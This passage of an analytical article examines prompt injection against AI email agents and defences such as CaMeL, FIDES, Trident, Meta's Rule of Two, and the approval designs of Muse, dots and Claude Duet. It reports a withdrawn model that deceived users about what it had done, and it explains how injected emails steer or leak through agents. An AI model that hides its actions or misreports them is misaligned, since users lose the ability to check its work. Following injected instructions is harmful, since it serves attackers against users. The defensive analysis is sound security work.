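Real attempts aren't independent. For Opus 4.5, the formula predicts 38% after ten attempts, close to the measured 33.6%, but 99% after 100 attempts, when the measured rate was 63%. Some test scenarios were evidently much harder to break than others, so further attempts on them achieved little. The table therefore probably overstates the risk from an attacker who keeps sending similar emails to one mailbox. It may understate the risk from one who learns from each failure, as the rise from under 1% to 96.7% against Sonnet shows.

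If an attacker writes to many people, the expected number of successes is the number of emails multiplied by the average success rate, whether or not the attempts are independent. If a company's 1,000 employees each receive one hostile email a month, that makes 12,000 a year. Their agents would obey about 16 of them at a rate of 0.13%, or 240 at the 2% rate that Claude Opus 4.6 had for email in LivePI.

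Those successes are unlikely to be spread evenly over the year. If all 1,000 agents run on the same model with the same standing instructions, an attack email that works on one will probably work on many others. The company could go months without an incident and then have hundreds in one morning.

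## CaMeL and FIDES: limiting what a message can cause

CaMeL and FIDES are two published designs that assume some emails will fool the model and aim to limit what it can then do. Such limits matter a great deal if one hostile email can fool hundreds of agents in a morning. Both designs use the dual-LLM pattern, which Simon Willison published in 2023. One model plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted content, while a second model reads that content but has no tools.

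### CaMeL: the plan comes before the reading

CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, comes from the 2025 paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* by Debenedetti and colleagues. *CaMeLoT*, a 2026 paper that builds on CaMeL, describes how the parts fit together. The planning model receives only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. When the program needs a fact from an email, the interpreter gives the text to the reading model, which returns the fact. The interpreter stores the fact with labels that record where it came from and who may see it. Before every tool call, it checks those labels against security policies.

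Suppose the user writes "send Anna the address from Ben's email". The planning model might write a program with four steps:

1. Find the latest email from Ben.
2. Have the reading model extract the address.
3. Look up Anna in the user's contacts.
4. Email the result of step 2 to Anna.

The planning model finishes this program before the interpreter opens Ben's email, and it never receives the email's text. If the email also contains a request for the user's tax return, only the reading model receives that request, and the reading model has no tools. The program has no step that opens the tax return or writes to anyone but Anna.

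Ben's message still determines what Anna receives. He can give a false address or trick the reading model into returning something else, such as a request for money. Anna would then receive that text in the user's name. The program could require separate fields for the street, town and postcode, which would leave less room for other text, but the address could still be false.

Ben's message can also affect which parts of the program run. If the planning model added a step for a missing address, such as asking the user, an email without an address will trigger it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering. Untrusted data can select among the paths the program already contains, but it can't add a new one. All of this assumes that step 1 finds the real Ben. A program that searches for the display name "Ben" could pick an impostor's email.

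The labels also limit where data may go. A CaMeL policy can forbid the agent to email private data to somebody who has no right to read it. This protects the user if the reading model puts confidential text into an otherwise legitimate email. But Ben wrote only to the user, so a strict version of this policy would also block step 4, which the user asked for.

### How much work CaMeL still gets done

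Most of the evidence comes from AgentDojo, a test with 97 tasks in simulated office, banking, travel and Slack accounts, where testers plant hostile text in the data the agent reads. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks, three times each. With GPT-5.2 and no attacks, CaMeL completed 67% of the runs with its policies off and 38% with them on. With MiMo-v2.5, completion fell from 71% to 38%. The percentages are rough because there were only 16 tasks, but the drop was large with both models.

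Attackers succeeded in 5 of 622 attacked runs with CaMeL's policies off and in none of 588 with them on. Separating planning from reading therefore provided nearly all of the protection on these tasks. The policies stopped the last five attacks but roughly halved CaMeL's usefulness.

The policies still matter for email. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a step that a plan for the user's task wouldn't normally include, so the separation alone was usually enough to stop it. A mail agent's plans often include both reading private mail and sending messages, which gives an attacker more planned steps to exploit. The separation can also fail if the user's request is too open. Two of the five successful attacks needed a step that the plan shouldn't have included, but the user had told the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely. The planning model therefore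 wrote a program that would carry out any instructions in the file, which let the file's author control what the agent did.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested newer models on a version of AgentDojo in which a coordinating agent passes work to specialised ones, such as an email agent. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. With CaMeL in each agent but its policies turned off, the success rate was at most 0.5% for every model. The remaining attacks succeeded when one agent passed text it had read to another, and the second agent treated the text as an instruction. The researchers then gave the agents a separate channel for data, and none of the 949 attacks on each model succeeded.

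Even good models like Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 may still need CaMeL despite their low rates on AgentDojo, because AgentDojo's attacks are fixed and attackers who rewrite their emails after each failure do much better. CaMeL prevents attackers from adding steps to the plan, however cleverly they write, because the planning model never reads their text.

CaMeL also reduces performance less for better models. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, it lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures happened because the agent committed to a plan too early. If Ben's email says "same place as last year", an ordinary agent can search last year's mail, but CaMeL can do so only if its original plan allowed for that search.

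Garby and colleagues found flaws in CaMeL's software. The interpreter sometimes failed to mark data as secret, and information could leak when the program retried after an error. They built a replacement, with a computer-checked proof that its tracking rules are correct. Their agent, using GPT-5.2 with its checks always on, completed 75% of the banking runs. Part of the gain came from letting the planning model mark certain data as trusted in advance, which also weakens the protection.

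### FIDES: labels that follow the data

Microsoft's FIDES lets its planning model choose each step after seeing the result of the last, as an ordinary agent does, while the surrounding software tracks what has influenced the model. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system gives every piece of data two labels. One records whether an outsider could have tampered with the data, and the other records who may read it.

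When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result's labels carry the restrictions of both. Trusted and untrusted text together count as untrusted. If the accountant and Anna may read one document, and the accountant and Ben may read another, only the accountant may read a summary of both.

The model's context has labels too. Once the planning model reads a stranger's email, the software treats the model's later decisions as untrusted and can block it from sending or deleting anything. To avoid this, FIDES can put the email's text in a variable and show the planning model only the variable's name. In the Anna example, the planning model uses a reading model to extract the address from the hidden email, then passes the hidden result to the send tool. The policy can require a trusted recipient while accepting untrusted text in the body. It can also let the email go to Anna although Ben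 never wrote to her, because the decision to send it came from the user.

The planning model can also send a query with a fixed set of answers, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. A yes or no carries one bit of information, too little to contain an instruction, so a policy may allow the agent to act on the answer.

Microsoft released FIDES in May 2026 as an experimental part of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), developers label each data source and state what each tool accepts. Suppose the purchasing manager's agent reads the timber supplier's email directly and then tries to send an acceptance. The framework finds that the context contains untrusted text, which the send tool doesn't accept, and blocks the call before it runs, whether or not the model has detected an attack.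 If the developer has switched on approvals, the framework asks the manager to allow or reject the email and names the tool and the label that caused the block.

But the labels have to be right. If a developer forgets to label a source, the released version treats it as trusted and public. An unlabelled tool that reads attachments would therefore let a stranger's text through as if the user's own company had written it. Microsoft asked developers whether they wanted safer defaults.

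### Tasks, attacks and approvals

Costa and colleagues ran AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The table gives the share of tasks completed when there was no attack. The middle column is for an ordinary agent with label checks but no hidden variables.

| Type of task | No protection | Label checks only | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, calendar and files | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
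| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% |

Averaged over the four types, the unprotected agent completed 84% of tasks and FIDES completed 50%. FIDES reduced successful attacks from 152 to zero. With its policy checks switched off, 21 attacks succeeded because the planning model could still open a hidden variable and follow instructions inside it. The stronger reasoning model o1 handled the variables better and raised FIDES's result on travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

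Some of the researchers who built FIDES later argued that such comparisons are unfair because, in practice, people don't let an unprotected agent send email or move money without asking. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) instead compared FIDES with an ordinary agent that needs approval for every consequential action. With o3-mini, the ordinary agent completed 24% of tasks without any approval and FIDES completed 50%. With approvals allowed, both completed a similar share of tasks, but the ordinary agent needed about 48 approvals in total and FIDES about 19.

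Their improved version, Prudentia, gives the planning model the policies so that it can look for a plan that doesn't break them. It completed 59% of tasks without asking the user for approval. It can also ask the user to vouch for a whole email, so if an email lists ten jobs, the user approves it once instead of approving ten actions.

Approving ten jobs one by one is tedious, and people stop reading the requests. But vouching for the email is risky, because the agent then trusts every sentence in it, including any she overlooked. Kolluri and colleagues assumed in their tests that the user would catch any action that came from an attack. One reason to doubt this is that the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts. An approval request for a single email at least shows her what the agent is about to do.

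Both designs also take more computing and preparation. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that defences of this type use more tokens, although Prudentia needed about as many steps as an ordinary agent in a test on websites. Hiding text in variables requires a second model to read it, but the main model then doesn't have to process long emails. CaMeL needs a full description of what each tool returns, because the planning model writes its program before seeing any results.

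### The Agents Rule of Two

A company that doesn't want to track labels can use a much simpler policy. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties and says that an agent should have at most two of them in one session:

- It processes input that may be untrustworthy.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three properties should have supervision, through human approval or another reliable check. The rule draws on Willison's lethal trifecta, but the rule's third property includes changing things as well as sending data out, so it also covers attacks meant to destroy mail.

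A mail agent that reads strangers' messages, sees the user's correspondence and sends replies has all three properties. Meta uses an imaginary assistant named Email-Bot to show how a developer could remove one. Email-Bot could read mail only from trusted senders, but then it couldn't sort messages from strangers, the ones people most want help with. It could work without private data, for example in a test account, but that wouldn't help someone with a real inbox. Or it could send email only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. For most users, only the last option would keep the assistant useful.

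Checking drafts is safer than relying on a list of trusted recipients, because the invoice fraudsters of October 2026 wanted the email forwarded to a colleague, who would be on such a list.

Summer Yue's OpenClaw agent also had all three properties, so under the rule it needed a more reliable check than a chat message. Meta warns that following the rule isn't enough to prevent an agent's own mistakes, and that users may confirm a warning without thinking. The rule's advantage is that a buyer can apply it by asking three questions about a product, without seeing any code.

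### When the mail has to decide the plan

These designs suit a request like "Send Anna the address from Ben's email" because the user has already made every decision. With "Go through my inbox and deal with what's there", nearly every decision depends on the messages. The agent can't know whether it will need the calendar, the production schedule or a reply to a supplier until it has read the mail, and strict separation prevents the mail from influencing that choice. Critics therefore argue that these designs protect the agent by preventing it from doing the job.

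This problem mostly doesn't show up in the benchmark figures. Costa and colleagues counted the AgentDojo tasks in which the right actions depend on what the agent reads. They found about 20 among all 97 tasks, but only 2 among the 40 that involve email, calendars and files. FIDES's 59% on those 40 tasks therefore reflects its performance on errands and is little evidence of how well it would triage email.

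Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, built a test of 60 tasks, each requiring the agent to change its plan along the way and follow a helpful instruction from a third party. The tasks average about seven steps, twice as many as AgentDojo's. Li's group tried ten defences and found almost all either insecure or too restrictive. CaMeL and some others lost much of their usefulness because they depend on the initial plan.

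Defenders of separation answer that much triage is routine. The reading model can choose from a fixed menu, such as "schedule a meeting", "send the out-of-office reply" or "forward", and the software then follows a prewritten procedure. If nothing on the menu fits, the agent escalates. The timber supplier's email could fall under "change to an order", whose procedure would show the purchasing manager the original message and the deadline, and never reply by itself.

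*Trident* (2026) turns this answer into a system that measurably limits an attacker's influence. Its planning model never reads untrusted text but may receive answers from fixed lists, and the software counts how many bits of information those answers could carry. It also counts the signals an attacker can send by making an action fail. If the limits on these two channels add up to five bits, the attacker can choose among at most 2⁵, or 32, courses of action, all of which must comply with rules an administrator set beforehand. A computer-checked proof confirms this bound on the attacker's choices.

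*Trident* reports completion rates of 54% to 74% under attack, depending on the model, on 45 tasks whose plans depend to varying degrees on untrusted content. On average, this was better than CaMeL, FIDES and the other defences it was compared with. None of the attacks succeeded when a person had to approve doubtful actions.

Triage soon uses up such a budget, though. Putting each message into one of four folders takes two bits, so sorting 50 messages takes 100 bits, which allows about a million trillion trillion possible outcomes (2¹⁰⁰). A budget that large is not reassuring by itself. The user's protection comes from limiting each choice to four folders. If one of the four options were "delete", the same budget would let an attacker empty the inbox.

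What is on the menu therefore matters more than the size of the budget. The October fraudsters wanted the agent to do something seemingly harmless and routine, "Forward invoices to accounts payable". If the menu includes that action, they don't need to inject an instruction, because a convincing invoice is enough. *Trident* also concedes that no policy can always tell the user's intent from an attacker's when the request is something like "do what Jane's email says".

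The defenders' answer seems right for a good part of office mail, but nobody has measured how large that part is in a real inbox. If 80 of the consultant's 90 daily messages fit a routine, she can manage the ten decisions left, but if only 50 do, she has 40 and may begin approving them without reading. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar suggests approving safe, frequent actions automatically and saving human approval for rare, irreversible ones. For email, that would mean the agent labels messages freely but asks before sending to a new address or deleting anything permanently.

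McKerchar wrote in 2026 that no mainstream agent software had adopted CaMeL or the dual-LLM pattern, and that trial projects fail when companies restrict an agent so much that it achieves nothing.

### False content, wrong priorities and hidden mail

Labels record where a statement came from, but not whether it is true. For example, Costa and colleagues point out that a hostile email can still make the reading model produce an empty summary. They also did not count an attack as successful if it only changed the wording of an answer. Their result of zero successful attacks therefore does not rule out a digest containing an instruction for the purchasing manager to update a supplier's bank details.

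The agent that Garby and colleagues built failed in two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked it to read a file and make the payment described there, and the agent did so after an attacker had replaced the contents with a different payment. No label could have shown that the request was false. CaMeL's evaluation included the same case, which its designers had excluded from the threats they meant to stop.

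Priorities are just as exposed to manipulation. If the planning model queries whether a message is urgent, the answer is a single bit, which a pushy salesman wants to change. FIDES can guarantee that his message won't cause a payment or a leak, but not that it will stay below the timber supplier's in tomorrow's digest.

Over-blocking can happen even when the sender is honest. For example, the reading model might mistake the timber supplier's message for a newsletter, and the agent would then archive it. The plan came from the user, the model chose an answer from the permitted list, and no private data left the mailbox, so the software would allow the action without asking for approval.

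## Muse, dots and Claude Duet: what needs the user's approval

Software can record that a supplier's new bank details came from an outsider, but it can't tell whether they are genuine, so a mail agent has to ask a person. Three personal assistants that appeared in the autumn of 2026 read mail and act on it while the user does something else, and each waits for their approval before taking some actions. Meta released Muse on 8 September, and OpenAI released dots three weeks later. By late October, Anthropic was offering Claude Duet as a research preview.

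The companies describe their products as follows.

| | Muse | dots | Claude Duet |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it does unasked | Reads connected mail and works in the background | Pursues the user's goals between conversations, within limits she sets | Reads mail, writes a morning briefing, prepares drafts and next steps |
| What needs approval | Outside actions that the Sentinel holds for her | Actions she hasn't let the dot take on its own | Sending, paying, signing and deleting |
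| What she can change | Which accounts to connect | Which apps to connect, Custom Rules, pausing the dot | Which apps to connect |
| Who or what checks | The Sentinel, which the agent can't override, and then the user | A separate check before the dot acts, and the user | The user |
| Availability | Free, with phone, web and Mac apps | Plus, Pro and Business plans; on by default for Enterprise | Waitlist for Pro and Max subscribers in the US (October) |

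### Muse and the Sentinel

In *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, Sheasha (2026) explains that Meta designed Muse on the assumption that an attacker may already be influencing the agent through the data it reads. Meta therefore gives each user her own virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, in its cloud and divides the machine into two areas. One contains the agent, a browser, the user's files and any programs the agent writes for itself. The services that guard her passwords and look for attacks run in the other. An agent that gained full control of its own area still wouldn't control the rest of the machine.

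The agent also never receives the real credentials for the accounts it uses, so a hostile email can't make Muse reveal the user's Gmail password.

This isolation protects the mailbox much less, because the user has deliberately connected it, and Muse can send a foolish reply from her account without breaking out of anything. The Sentinel matters more here. Everything the agent does in the outside world passes through it, and the agent can't override it. Separate models and classifiers inspect the main model's inputs and outputs, partly to catch prompt injection.

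When an action needs the user's approval, software outside the agent asks the user and receives the answer, so the model can't misrepresent either the request or the reply. If the model wrote its own approval requests, an attacker who had fooled it could make it describe "forward this invoice to accounts payable" as "archive four newsletters". If the user's answer came back through the model, the model could report an approval the user never gave.

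Summer Yue gave her agent the rule about waiting for approval only in a chat message, which its software could lose. A rule in the Sentinel would still apply if Muse lost the whole conversation, as long as the rule covers deletions.

The Sentinel still has to identify what an action does, which may be harder for some accounts than for others. Meta worked with service providers on an initial set of connectors, so it should know which request deletes an email and which only opens it. But Muse can also write its own connectors for services Meta hasn't covered. If Muse uses one to send a request to an accounting program, the Sentinel can detect the request but may struggle to identify that it replaces a supplier's account number.

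Meta had used Muse internally since early 2026. Sheasha writes that it was the first time he and his colleagues had let software run unattended with access to their inboxes, calendars and a command line, "which didn't always work out as planned". The admission is welcome, but a count of the mishaps would be more useful. He also says that Muse will still make mistakes. Meta, which built the safeguards, expects them to make those mistakes much rarer and much less damaging.

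Meta has backed the forecast with a bounty program. Since launch day, anyone can earn up to $300,000 for reporting flaws in Muse, including up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects a single user. That is enough to pay for months of work, unlike the $1,000 prize in the hackmyclaw contest. But the bounty will produce public evidence only if Meta publishes how many people claimed it and for what. A criminal with an attack that works on thousands of users could also earn far more by keeping it secret.

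### dots and Custom Rules

OpenAI lets the user set more of the limits. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), each dot has its own computer and works in the apps the user connects. The user gives it goals and defines what it may do on its own through Custom Rules. A separate check also runs before a dot acts, so the agent's own judgement that an action is fine isn't supposed to be enough.

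In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, looks up the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once she approves. The dot can read and compare without permission but needs it to make a claim in her name, which is a sensible place to stop. It is also a good approval request, because she knows she bought the television and can decide in seconds whether she wants $300 back.

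With Custom Rules, the user has to think of a rule before she needs it, a problem Pattie Maes complained about in the 1990s. In an invoice fraud, the rule "Ask me before you spend money" wouldn't stop a dot from replacing a supplier's account number, because no money moves at that moment. A rule's wording also affects how reliably software can enforce it. Ordinary software can check whether an email is going outside the company, but deciding whether an email is "sensitive" takes judgement, so a model has to apply that rule, and models don't always apply rules consistently.

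The information given to the separate check matters just as much. If the check reads the supplier's email along with the proposed action, the lie that fooled the dot may fool the check too. If it sees only the action and the user's rules, the email can't influence it, but it also can't detect that the sender's address is wrong. A buyer with a lot of money at stake should ask OpenAI which information the check receives.

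OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese launch announcement, says that a dot can connect to more than 4,000 apps and that its owner can give it orders in ChatGPT, through Slack and Teams, or by text message. Because Slack and Teams also carry other people's messages, OpenAI has to make sure that a dot never treats a colleague's remark there as an order from its owner. Zhao and colleagues found that OpenClaw made this mistake in group chats.

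OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* says that users can pause their dot at any time. To help in an emergency like Yue's, the pause has to act on the software directly.

dots have also spread faster through offices than a cautious employer might expect. In Enterprise workspaces they became available by default on 18 November unless an administrator opted out. On 2 December, OpenAI added its Plus plan worldwide and extended availability to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. Users of personal accounts have to be 18 or older.

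### Claude Duet's pause

Anthropic names sending, paying, signing and deleting as the actions for which Duet stops to get the user's approval. This list is easier to remember than a set of personal rules, and it works for people who never open the settings.

Anthropic's product page, *Claude Duet*, promises more loosely that the agent "waits for your ok when it matters". Its example is an invented owner of a café chain who is opening a branch in Chicago and raising money from an investor called Harbor. The page is advertising, so it is evidence of what Anthropic wants Duet to do, not of what Duet does.

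The first is a payment. Duet has filled in a form for a health permit, and the county charges $640. The owner sees the amount and its purpose, then approves the payment in Link, a separate payment service. The request expires in eight minutes. The short limit stops anyone from using a forgotten approval days later, but it also rushes the owner, and fraudsters rely on people rushing.

In the second, she tells Duet to send her slides to Elena at Harbor. It writes the email and asks "Send from you?" The question matters even though she has just told it to send the slides, because the draft also contains a link to the data room, the online folder of company documents for investors. She may well want Elena to have the link, but the approval request is her only chance to notice that the email shares more than she asked for, and she will notice only if she reads the draft.

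The third moment comes after the fee is paid, when Duet reports that it has asked the county for an inspection on 6 or 7 November. The example shows no approval request for that. The dates may have been on the form she had already approved, or Duet may have picked them on a booking page, which isn't strictly sending. Either way, the county now expects her on one of those days. People can do much of what they do by email through web forms instead, so a pause before sending has to cover forms too to protect her from unwanted commitments.

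Claude doesn't always pause for approval before sending email, because a user can set its email connection to send without asking. Apps she has connected in the ordinary Claude app are available in Duet from the first message. The permission to send may carry over too, so anyone who has changed that setting may want to check before using Duet with her email.

### One request to change bank details

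Suppose the purchasing manager gets an email, apparently from the timber supplier, saying that his company has changed banks and asking her to pay for the ash into a new account. The email is a fraud aimed at her, with no hidden text or instructions to an AI. She has connected her assistant to her mail and her company's accounting program.

The table shows what each company's general rules imply for the four things an assistant could do with this email. "Open" marks the points those rules don't settle.

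| Step | Muse | dots | Claude Duet |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the change in her briefing | No approval | No approval | No approval |
| Reply to confirm the change | Goes through the Sentinel; open whether it asks her | Depends on her rules and the separate check | Asks her |
| Replace the account number | Goes through the Sentinel; open whether it recognises the change as risky | Open, unless she has a rule that covers records | Open, since editing a record is not sending, paying, signing or deleting |
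| Pay the next invoice | Goes through the Sentinel; open whether it asks her | Depends on her rules and the separate check | Asks her |

The third row is the one to worry about. Changing the account number does no immediate harm, so it looks like clerical work. The payment, perhaps three weeks later, looks large and risky and will probably trigger an approval request. But that request will be for the right amount, to the right supplier, for timber that really arrived. Anthropic's sample payment request shows a sum and a purpose but no account number. If the timber request looked the same, a careful manager would approve it, because everything she could see would be correct.

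Muse's defences against prompt injection wouldn't catch this email, because it never tries to give Muse an order. Muse's isolated computer would work as intended but wouldn't stop the fraud. Having the approval request bypass the model helps by preventing the fraudster from influencing how the request describes the action, but it doesn't help her judge whether the supplier has really changed banks.

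With dots, she can deal with most of this herself by writing a rule such as "never change payment details, and show me the original email if anyone asks you to". This works better than a rule about spending money, and ordinary software could enforce the first half by blocking the dot's access to the payment fields. But writing the rule requires knowing about this kind of fraud, and people who know about it are less likely to fall for it anyway.

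Duet's fixed list protects the manager who has never heard of the fraud, but only at the second and fourth steps. Adding "changing payment details" to the list would close the gap with almost no extra interruptions. The old formula for when to ask implies that the assistant should have her check unless the chance of fraud is below 1 in 4,400, given that $88,000 is at stake and a phone call takes $20 worth of her time.

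No product asks for approval in the first row, and none reasonably could, so her safety there depends on how accurately the summary describes the email.

### Flaws that outsiders found in Muse

The tables describe what the companies have published. Outside evidence exists mainly for Muse, and it concerns break-ins, not bad decisions about mail.

On 21 September, the security researcher Patrick Wardle disclosed a flaw in Muse's Mac app. *Meta patched Muse's zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (Columbus, 2026) reports that malicious software already running on a user's Mac could have taken over the user's agent. In a demonstration, Wardle used a hijacked Muse session to locate a linked iPhone. Meta removed the setting responsible within a day.

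Malware on a person's computer can do plenty of harm without Muse, but the agent extended its reach to a separate device, the phone. Whoever controls the user's session may also be able to press "allow", unless the approval request arrives on another device or requires a fresh login. Keeping approval requests away from the model does not protect against such an attacker.

Muse passed 2.5 million downloads in its first 13 days, according to figures Columbus cites. He found that corporate security teams had no central way to see what it could access. A purchasing manager who connects her work email to a free assistant risks her employer's money, and the employer may have no way to know she has done so.

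Two further reports concern the virtual machines. *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026), a Reuters story of 27 September carried by Deccan Chronicle, describes a flaw that could have let an attacker into a user's virtual machine, which holds her files and the credentials for her connected accounts. An outside researcher had reported the flaw through Meta's bounty programme, and Meta strengthened its safety warning. In *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape’ Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*, Koebler (2026) reported for 404 Media on a flaw that could have let a Muse user out of her virtual machine and into sensitive internal databases at Meta. The company fixed it just before the launch.

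These reports are awkward for a product whose safety case begins with an isolated computer. They are also partly encouraging, because Meta repaired one flaw before the public could use the product, and an outsider who could have sold another reported it through the reward scheme. Still, a serious flaw in the isolation so close to launch suggests that there may be more. The reports don't show how often Muse misreads an email or asks for approval when it should.

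Meta has also kept changing the product. *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in October the company introduced safeguards for agents that act on a user's behalf, along with the Muse Wonder models, which are meant to help agents remember details and complete complex tasks. Better memory could help agents keep track of instructions on long jobs, but what a user learned in September about the old model's reliability applies only loosely to a new one.

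### What reviewers have seen

Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, tried dots before the launch. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) summarises his account. His dot turned down a radio show's request because it clashed with his schedule, answered questions from a bookkeeper, and drafted an email to a lawyer about a new vacation policy. It also helped complete an insurance broker's form by finding the lease, searching city websites and checking budget documents. After limited testing, Newton called it highly capable and said it had impressed him the most of these agents.

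The insurance form is the most impressive item, since it took several sources and would have been an hour of tedious work. The radio request is more relevant to the question of approval. People move appointments for invitations they care about, so a clash alone doesn't settle whether to decline, and the calendar doesn't show which of two things Newton would rather do. A dot that had to ask about every clash would be tiresome, but a producer who is turned down will book someone else.

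Siegler has let all three products filter his inbox but still refuses their drafts. The two columnists, who write about technology for a living, offer encouraging anecdotes but don't report error rates.

More worryingly, the same summary says that the day before the dots launch, OpenAI announced it had scrapped a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and hadn't done. dots launched on the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI says is much better aligned. OpenAI was right to withdraw the newer model. In a mail agent, this kind of deception would be serious. A user who approves a reply and then reads "sent" stops thinking about it, and if the reply never went out, the timber supplier's deadline passes. A record of actions that the harness makes as the tool calls run is a much better check than the agent's own report.

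Muse is free, and Mark Zuckerberg has said that Meta will take a cut of transactions. Meta therefore earns nothing when a user is asked to approve a purchase and decides against it. This is a reason for outsiders to test purchases in particular, though it is not evidence that Meta has weakened its approval requests.

### Do people read what they approve?

All of these safeguards end with a person deciding whether to approve a request. The best figures on how people respond to such requests come from programming. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93% of the agent's permission requests.

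Most of what a good agent proposes deserves approval, so a 93% approval rate can't by itself prove that approval is a formality, though people often cite it as proof. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests and 5 of them are mistakes. A careful user refuses those 5 and 2 others that she doesn't want. A careless user who refuses 7 at random to feel in charge has the same 93% approval rate, but she probably catches none of the mistakes.

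Telling them apart requires knowing which requests were wrong. The clinic experiment ensured this by planting faulty drafts. All three companies could run the same test on volunteers without much difficulty, planting requests to change a supplier's account number among a normal week's approvals.

Other Anthropic figures, from February 2026, show that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approval requests in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. So they were still paying attention, but had moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when it went wrong.

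For programming, that may be an improvement. A programmer can run the code, see that it fails, and go back to yesterday's version. Mistakes in email are harder to undo. Watching also requires the user to be present, and these assistants are sold on their ability to work while the user is elsewhere. Given the figures, we should therefore expect people to switch off approvals for email once the requests become tedious, and we have little reason to hope that they will supervise in some other way.

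### Fewer requests or more

The usual way to make approval less tedious is to ask for it less often and choose more carefully which actions to ask about. A rough calculation shows when this works. Suppose an assistant takes 30 actions a day in the consultant's name and gets 1% of them wrong. Over 250 working days, it makes 75 mistakes. If it asks about every action and she catches a third of the mistakes, as the doctors did, 50 get through.

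Now suppose the assistant asks about only five actions a day, and those five include 80% of the mistakes. About one request in 21 is wrong, compared with one in 100 before, so she has a reason to keep reading them. If she catches 90% of the mistakes she sees, she stops 54, and 21 get through, less than half as many as before. She is also interrupted only a sixth as often.

The result depends on how well the assistant chooses what to ask about. With these numbers, asking less is better as long as the five requests include more than 37% of the mistakes. But if she caught 80% of the mistakes when asked about everything, the five requests would have to include 89% of them to do as well.

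Anthropic has some evidence, again from programming, on how well such a selection can work. In response to the 93% figure, it built a classifier that decides which of Claude Code's actions can go ahead without the user's approval. In its own test, the classifier let through 17% of a sample of 52 overreaching actions and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary ones. Catching 83% would be enough for the consultant who skims but slightly too little for the one who reads everything. However, the sample is small, and overreaching by a programming agent is a different problem from believing a forged email. No comparable figure is public for the separate check in dots.

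The case against asking for fewer approvals is strongest when someone is trying to deceive the agent. A fraudster writes an email to make the action look routine, so an agent that asks only when it has doubts won't ask when the user needs it to. If the agent learns when to ask from the user's past answers, it will conclude from thirty quick approvals of a timber supplier's invoices that anything to do with those invoices is safe.

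Both sides are right about different actions, which supports McKerchar's advice to save approval for rare, irreversible ones. A changed account number should also need approval, and the harness can detect one without using the model. Duet's list of four actions comes close to this approach, but including "sending" means too many approvals for somebody who answers fifty emails a day, and it doesn't cover changes to the supplier's record.

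The assistant could also ask for a little more than a tap. For a change of bank details, it could show the old and new account numbers side by side and ask the user to enter the name of the person she spoke to on the phone. Someone approving by habit can press "allow" without calling anyone, but to enter a name she would have to either make the call or invent the name.
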